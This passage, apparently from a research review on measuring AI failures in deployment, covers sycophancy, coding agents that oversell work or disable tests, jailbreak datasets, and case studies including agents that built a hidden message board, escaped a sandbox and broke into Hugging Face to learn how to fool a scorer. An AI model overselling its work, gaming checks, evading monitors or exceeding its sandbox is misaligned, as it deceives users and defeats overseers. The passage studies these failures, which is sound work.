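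corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Assume, for illustration, that the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, which are invented but plausible figures for a judge model. In 1,000 conversations of which 53 are sycophantic, it would correctly flag about 42 and wrongly flag about 47 of the other 947. The measured rate would be 9%, and more than half the flags would be false alarms.

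| Conversations | Rate the grader reported | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| All requests for guidance | 9% | 5% |
| With pushback | 18% | 17% |
| About relationships | 25% | 27% |
| About spirituality | 38% | 44% |

With these error rates, the correction lowers observed rates that are under 20% and raises those that are over 20%. This is because the grader's false alarms outnumber the cases it misses when sycophancy is rare, and the reverse is true when it is common. After the correction, relationship conversations would be about five times as likely to be sycophantic as the average guidance conversation, rather than nearly three times.

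This calculation assumes that the grader makes the same errors on every subject. If it often mistook sympathy for sycophancy in relationship conversations, its specificity there might be only 85%, and the 25% would shrink to about 15%. Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that researchers can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the judge behaves the same way on each. If Opus 4.7 were sycophantic in subtler ways than Opus 4.6, the grader would miss more of it and the improvement would look larger than it was.

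Researchers estimate the judge's error rates by having people label a sample of conversations. They can also start from the rate people found in that sample and use the judge only to adjust it. For example, if people found sycophancy in 6% of the sample, while the judge found it in 8% of the sample and 9% of all conversations, the simplest version of this method adds the judge's one-point difference to the 6%, giving 7%.

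Neither approach can correct for a very poor judge without more human labels. With a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 95%, the denominator of the correction is only 0.15, so each extra point in the observed rate adds almost seven points to the corrected one. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an even worse case, a judge for deployed transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of known failure patterns. It reported no failures in one batch, and no correction can recover the true rate from that result.

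### Signs of harm in 1.5 million chats

A sycophantic reply may do no harm, so another team led by Anthropic researchers looked for signs that conversations were distorting what people believed or did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They checked whether the user risked forming false beliefs, handing moral judgements over to Claude, or letting Claude make their personal decisions. They call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or does next.

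Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This is far below the 9% in the guidance study, mainly because it covers all use, including programming, rather than only requests for guidance, and because it counts only conversations in which Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. Ordinary sycophancy usually counts as mild. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The 8% can include conversations without sycophancy, since regularly asking Claude for moral verdicts can be enough to count.

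Among conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, sycophantic validation was the most common cause and outright invention was rare. In one pattern, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or government agencies were persecuting the user. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. In most groups of similar conversations, the distortion grew as the chat went on. These descriptions come from summaries that a language model wrote to protect users' privacy, and the team noticed that the summaries weren't always accurate.

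Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, the user had acted on Claude's advice in a way that didn't reflect their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. Both figures could be too low, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

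But with behaviour this rare, false alarms could also make the figures too high. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless conversations, which is more than 0.076%. The team reports that over 95% of its classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a person's rating. That counts a moderate case rated as severe as a match, so it doesn't show how many of the severe cases were real. An earlier screening step reduced the risk of false alarms by removing most irrelevant conversations, but it lost about a tenth of the moderate and severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

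They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots. Users who seemed to have adopted a distorted belief also gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that users had acted on or accepted judgements that weren't their own, and these signs often included regret.

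Anthropic tested whether its own preference model shared the bias in these ratings. The team generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then selected the answer that the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. The model was therefore less biased than raw user ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage disempowering replies.

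In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Models may have become worse in this respect, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Fewer people may also have been rating simple errors as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

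### Coding agents that oversell their work

Researchers can compare what a coding agent told its user with the commands it ran and the results it got. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the AI research organisation Transluce, does this for about 8,600 sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset of developers working with agents on their own projects, and the rest came from Transluce.

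Transluce looked for two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means leading the user to think that work is more complete or better tested than it is. Monitor evasion means weakening a review or check without the user's permission, for example by disabling tests. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
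|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about a planned feature, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final. The user then asked where the answers had come from. If the user's satisfaction is the proxy for success, a false report of success can serve the same purpose as a doctored test. Such behavior isn't always reward hacking in the strict sense, though, since many sessions have no test or score to exploit.

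Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions. While refining the judge's instructions, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict and reviewed the disagreements. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of clean sessions could produce a rate of 1.8% through errors alone. That is unlikely here, because the low rates in Transluce's own sessions mean the judge wrongly flagged almost none of them. If it was about as accurate on SWE-chat, most of the cases it found there were real by Transluce's definition.

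The difference between the two sets of sessions shows how much the rate depends on who uses the agent and for what. Almost half the severe monitor evasion came from one SWE-chat user, perhaps because that user's instructions contained detailed rules about code review. Agents can evade review only when a user has asked for it, so careful users may record more violations than careless ones.

For a similar reason, Transluce warns that its results can't rank models. Developers choose different models for different work, and each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat*, only one system answered each prompt in the dataset. A fair comparison would have to give every model the same tasks.

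The rate may also be much higher on difficult work than the 2% average. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a heavy user describes agents that make sloppy or incomplete work look good, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check automatically. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that researchers should report overselling separately for easy and hard tasks.

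In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects and counted a failure when the developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. Overall failure rates fell over time, but agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up a growing share of the failures.

False reports can make up a growing share of failures even as their number falls. If failures fell from 20 to 10 per 100 sessions while the share that were false reports rose from 10% to 15%, false reports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 sessions. The method also can't detect false reports that the developer believed, which do the most damage. Transluce's judge can catch some of these because it compares the agent's claims with the session's record.

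### What user reports can count

Reward Hacking in the Wild is a public collection of complaints about AI agents, gathered from GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X. *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026) describes its 3,607 reports, which date from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model sorted the reports into 14 categories, with more than one category allowed per report, and nobody has verified all the reports.

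Despite the collection's name, its classifier labelled only 6.0% of the reports as reward hacking, 2.4% as faking a metric and 1.2% as tampering with tests. The largest category is overeagerness (43.4%), where an agent does the task and then does other things without permission.

The collection can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions were run by the people who might have reported a problem. The 3,607 reports would be 0.36% of a million sessions, or 0.00036% of a billion. The sycophancy category contains 9.1% of the reports, which isn't comparable to Anthropic's 9% because that figure is a share of all conversations.

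The proportions within the collection are also an unreliable guide to what agents do. A user notices at once when an agent deletes a folder, but may never find out that it changed a test. Reports of test tampering are therefore probably rare partly because successful tampering is hard to see. Vaughan reports that 20.5% of the incidents caused significant or severe harm, but the share among all failures is probably far lower, because people are more likely to write about a lost database than a wasted minute.

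Smaller collections contain stronger evidence about each case. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in deception. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) summarises a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that documented nearly 700 cases of agents and chatbots ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving people. Such lists can show that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory and help testers recreate it, but they also can't show how often it happens, because they don't count the total number of sessions.

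### Jailbreak attempts in real traffic

The early evidence on how people jailbreak models came from prompts they shared online. *Do Anything Now* (August 2023) collected and tested such prompts, and researchers still use them. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), for example, includes them among its test attacks.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how jailbreaks changed between February and December 2023. They would have preferred to test detectors on AI companies' own traffic, but privacy restrictions prevented this. Instead, they combined JailbreakHub, the collection from the 2023 study, with prompts from a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and added ordinary chatbot queries. The resulting dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries.

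A detector trained on the first month of this data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts kept the miss rate at about 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless queries. This worked because the shared jailbreaks changed gradually, and Piet and colleagues expect it to fail against completely new kinds of attack. The dataset can't show how common jailbreaks were, because the researchers decided how many of each kind of prompt to include. They also used votes to estimate how often people used each prompt from the voting website.

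*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. It reports 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 unsuccessful ones, together 5% of the conversations.

However, they identified jailbreaks with software that scores text for toxicity. They counted an attempt when the user's text was toxic, and a success when the model's was too. This method counts it as a successful jailbreak when a user swears at a chatbot and it swears back, but treats a polite request that gets a model to help with hacking as a normal conversation. The 5% figure therefore measures toxic language. Two of the datasets also come from red-teaming events at a hacker conference, where attacks should be unusually common.

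Creo and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks were no more complex than ordinary conversations, and infer that there is a practical limit to how sophisticated people's attacks become. Under this definition, the result is weak evidence about skilled attackers, who may avoid toxic language. The one clear change over time was a drop in toxic replies in June 2023, which they attribute to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

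The closest thing to a recent figure for the share of queries that are jailbreak attempts comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reports a 0.05% refusal rate for Anthropic's newer safety classifiers. The classifiers ran in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The rate includes harmless questions that they wrongly flagged, and leaves out attacks that they missed or that concerned subjects they don't cover. The attacks they caught therefore made up at most 0.05% of queries, but all attempts together could have made up more.

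To turn this into a rate of jailbreak attempts, Anthropic would need people to review a sample of the blocked queries and a much larger sample of those that got through. It would also need to count users, because one determined attacker can send thousands of queries.

Collections of shared prompts may be becoming less useful as attackers change their methods. Stevens's report for the security company Bitsight, *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, covers activity from July 2025 to July 2026. Bitsight's researchers found people discussing jailbreaks in forums, code repositories, Telegram channels, direct messages and conversations that resembled a marketplace. Some had moved from copying fixed prompts to disguising requests and switching between models. A dataset of public prompts would miss the private exchanges, and a single company's logs would contain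 only part of an attack that used several companies' models.

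## Case reports of single failures

Researchers can use collections of conversations and sessions to estimate how often failures occur, but seldom to learn how a particular failure came about. For four failures in 2025 and 2026, the companies involved published enough detail for outsiders to follow the events and judge the proposed cause.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could tell something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

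In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and others involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

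Changes that look mild on their own can add up. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 5% of the time, and three changes each give agreement one extra point of reward. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues used, with β = 1, any one of these changes would raise agreement to about 13%, and all three together would raise it to about 51%.

Users got more balanced answers after OpenAI restored the old version, so the update almost certainly caused the problem. It is less certain which part of the update did. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up reward. The explanation is plausible because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, but outsiders can't check it.

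Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests had gone well, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several of them were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of the good results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

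The user trial was a weak check on this update. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just added the same kind of clicks to the training rewards. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well in the trial.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let personality or reliability problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to announce subtle updates and said it might let volunteers try some models early. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI announces updates, but they can't see whether testers' doubts now block a launch.

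### The goblins

The spread of the word "goblin" through OpenAI's models did little harm, but its cause is easier to trace. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to check for them too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming until GPT-5.4 produced a bigger rise a few months later.

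That second rise led investigators to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain the difference without any effect from training. Better evidence that training contributed comes from OpenAI's audit of its datasets. In 76.2% of them, the reward for sounding nerdy gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same task without those words.

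OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. During training, however, mentions of the creatures also increased without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the models' answers then went into fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

The evidence that the reward favoured goblins is strong, but the evidence that the habit spread from there is weaker. Two rates can rise together for a common reason, and OpenAI says only that its findings suggest such a spread. The clearest test would be to train the same model again without the reward. The company has since both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, so a drop in goblin mentions wouldn't show which change mattered more. It has not explained why the reward favoured goblins.

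OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The company therefore instructed its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the instruction became public in late April, when OpenAI posted a Codex file online. OpenAI published its explanation within days.

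Investigators could trace this habit because they could count uses of the word "goblin". A reward that slightly favoured agreement could make a habit of agreeing spread in the same way, but investigators would have no single word to search for.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations.

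| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the US Treasury secretary that Amazon researchers have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, and Anthropic takes both offline |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
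| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut everyone off.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public description of the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new capability.

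Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who also thought the government had overreacted. She said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people normally ask when defending software. But officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

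The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official said the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes, with no details of the threat.

In the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce secretary for the technical evaluations behind the order and whether other public models had the same capability. In July, Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, does such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested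 both the original and the improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

The only public evidence that the jailbreak was serious is officials' statements, while Anthropic's tests and an expert to whom Anthropic gave Amazon's report support the view that it was minor. Anthropic's tests are the more informative evidence because Anthropic named the models it compared, and other researchers could repeat the tests if they had the report.

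Anthropic's descriptions are not entirely consistent. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its account of 30 June mentions the exploit code and calls the work routine and defensive. Yet when Anthropic later listed what Fable 5's classifiers should block, it put developing exploits in a high-risk category. The code may have been harmless in this case, but it resembles something the safeguards were meant to stop.

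The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan describe an earlier fight over military use of Anthropic's models and officials' anger that the company had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos. They cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

To get the model back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. The fix therefore probably did more to settle the dispute than to keep information from attackers. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster notice of significant jailbreaks.

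Before the launch, government, private and internal teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower ones were likely to exist, so the testing hadn't missed anything the company claimed to have ruled out. But Anthropic and the government had not agreed on which findings should stop a release. Anthropic thought that withdrawing a model for any narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. Waiting for a universal jailbreak, however, would mean ignoring a narrow one that exposed a critical flaw. Partly for this reason, Anthropic and its partners then drafted a severity scale.

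### Who can report a jailbreak

Amazon could contact Anthropic directly, and its chief executive could reach a cabinet member the same day. Few researchers have that kind of access. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* with Gleave, emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

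According to an August 2026 article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, both required researchers to apply for a place and sign a confidentiality agreement. It was unclear whether participants could warn another company whose model had the same weakness.

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement. Participants can tell other affected companies and publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, where a jailbreak could be at least as dangerous. Gleave and Barton-Cooper think Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because it was under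 more pressure over them.

They propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports, notify every affected developer and the government at once, and let researchers publish after a fixed period. The software industry has had a similar body since 1988. A clearing house might have helped in June by giving officials an assessment from someone other than Anthropic or Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and a business partner.

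### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking skills.

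OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to 12 May, two months earlier, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a software service they shared. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they turned the service into a message board and, by 26 May, had found a way onto the internet. One team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service, and security staff repaired and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The staff leading the response didn't know about the message board, and testing resumed.

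By 8 July agents had a new board, and from 10 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, which then locked them out. They then broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led the company to stop the tests.

OpenAI first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them access to agents' messages and written reasoning.

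The scorer made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had, so the intrusion gained them nothing. OpenAI later agreed on this point, though it still described looking up solutions as a main reason for the intrusion.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, which fits the finding from ImpossibleBench that models cheat less when they have an acceptable way to fail. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken.

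The agents also influenced one another, as in Vaid's experiments. About 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, although many had written that it was outside their task or unethical. Of the 533 active on the board during the attack, more than 90% took part. Most agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat, so this rate doesn't apply to agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 were at most a few per cent of the total. Some agents read the messages and refused to help.

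How training produced this behaviour is much less certain. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It says that reinforcing the probing "may have contributed" to the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate training. They also couldn't run the model themselves, so they couldn't test whether solvable tasks would have prevented the intrusion.

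The investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates they covered and could remove non-public information from their report. Because of the volume, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also faked some recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious.

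The intrusion is well established because Hugging Face detected it independently and published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). The agents' motives are less certain because they were inferred from a partly automated reading of the agents' reasoning.

The case is also weak evidence about ordinary use of ChatGPT. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off the classifiers that block hacking. OpenAI also hadn't applied its monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

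### The warnings and the response

In each case somebody had noticed a problem before the company took decisive action.

| Case | Early warning | What led to action | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Testers' unease before launch | User feedback and other signals after release | At least 3 days |
| Goblins | A word count in November 2025 | A larger rise with GPT-5.4 | About 4 months |
| Fable 5 | Amazon's report to Anthropic | A government order | At most 3 days |
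| Hugging Face | A team's observations in late May | A security alert on 19 July | About 8 weeks |

More tests would have helped with GPT-4o, where nobody had measured sycophancy, but would have helped less with the Hugging Face failure, because it occurred during a test. Tests that run one agent at a time also can't show what hundreds might do with a shared message board.

OpenAI's staff saw early signs in all three of its cases but treated them as a question of tone, a harmless quirk or an ordinary security fault. The company's 2025 promises applied to decisions to launch a model, so they didn't cover research models it never planned to release. After the intrusion, it also set rules for internal work. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

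Early warnings look clearer in hindsight. If OpenAI's testers felt that something was slightly off about every update, their unease about this one would have been little use as a warning. The company hasn't said how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how many good releases a stricter rule would delay.

These cases are also unusual because they became public. User complaints, a posted file, a government order and a victim's disclosure drew attention to them. A failure that only the developer noticed might never have become public. The developers also wrote much of the record, and they have reasons to present themselves well.

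A single case also can't establish a failure rate. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the April update was one of those five and the only bad one, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Calculating a rate would also require a count of the sessions without incidents.

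## Assessments of new models by developers and outside testers

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that reports their own safety tests. Each developer decides which behaviours to test and how to score them, so a reader can rarely compare two companies' cards directly.

### What the cards report

OpenAI's system cards cover jailbreaks more explicitly than sycophancy or reward hacking. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests for fixed jailbreak prompts and for attacks that develop over several turns. The headings of its chapters on safety, robustness and alignment don't mention sycophancy or reward hacking, though some of the tests examine similar behavior. One gives the model a honeypot, a planted chance to cheat, while it works on difficult ExploitGym problems. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face.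 Another test checks whether the model deceives users when its search tool is broken.

OpenAI had listed less sycophancy among GPT-5's significant advances in the model's 2025 system card. A change of headings makes the trend harder to follow, but it doesn't mean that the company stopped testing for sycophancy.

Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI amended it to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and how the honeypot test related to training. The timing matters because developers may have adjusted a model, even unintentionally, to pass a test that existed during training. OpenAI also added that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

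OpenAI published the card for its current model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, reproduces its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). He reports that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example and says that extra instructions in Codex make such omissions much rarer. These omissions are close to what Transluce calls overselling. OpenAI also found that jailbreak resistance had worsened, and changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly fixed.

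Anthropic released its current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. For part of their card, it ran automated behavioural audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10 for each state of interest. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links the state to a specific choice the model made. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that reach this threshold, a measure that tests recording only the model's behaviour cannot provide.

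Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave automated safety results as changes from an earlier model. Readers could see that a score had moved by a few points, but not how often the model failed.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct comparison in summer 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's models. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company except o3. OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. All those models are now old, and even then the tested versions weren't the products people were using, because both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards around their models for the exercise.

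### Gray Swan's tracker

An outside tester can run the same tests on different developers' models. Gray Swan does this with its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The tracker launched on 1 December 2026. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's reward hacking benchmark, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Tests such as ImpossibleBench,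 where cheating means passing a faulty test, would not cover this kind of failure.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, covers a comparison of how often 20 models cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The rate was 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

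The large gaps are more informative than the small ones. Even with 500 runs per model, the difference between Astra and Sol would be only one or two runs. The averages also don't show where the cheating happened. A 4% average could come from a model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or from one that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. The developer could look for a specific fault in the first model, but the second might cheat at almost anything.

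The tracker has separate jailbreak benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons, each covering 54 models. Both use single messages and longer conversations. The score is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so it doesn't measure how well a model resists someone who keeps trying.

| Model | Reward hacking | Chemical jailbreaks | Biological jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
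| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The tracker also has a sycophancy benchmark, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64.4% on FIGS, but this difference doesn't establish that Google fixed much of the problem. FIGS applies five turns of pressure in scenarios chosen to be hard, so the two percentages could differ this much even if the models were equally sycophantic.

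### Whether good results go together

The three models in the table rank in the same order on every measure. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the same company released two of them together. A developer that spends more on safety may do better on several tests even if none of the behaviours affects another.

Grok's results varied across the three problems. Grok 4.6 had the fewest sycophantic failures of the eight models on FIGS, but Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's reward hacking runs, and Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's ranking. Some of this contrast may come from changes between releases. Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, did worst on both FIGS and the reward hacking benchmark.

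Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios in six categories, including honesty, manipulation and robustness. They found that even the best models had gaps in specific categories. A good reward hacking score is therefore not a reliable guide for a company choosing a chatbot to give advice.

### Who pays and who approves

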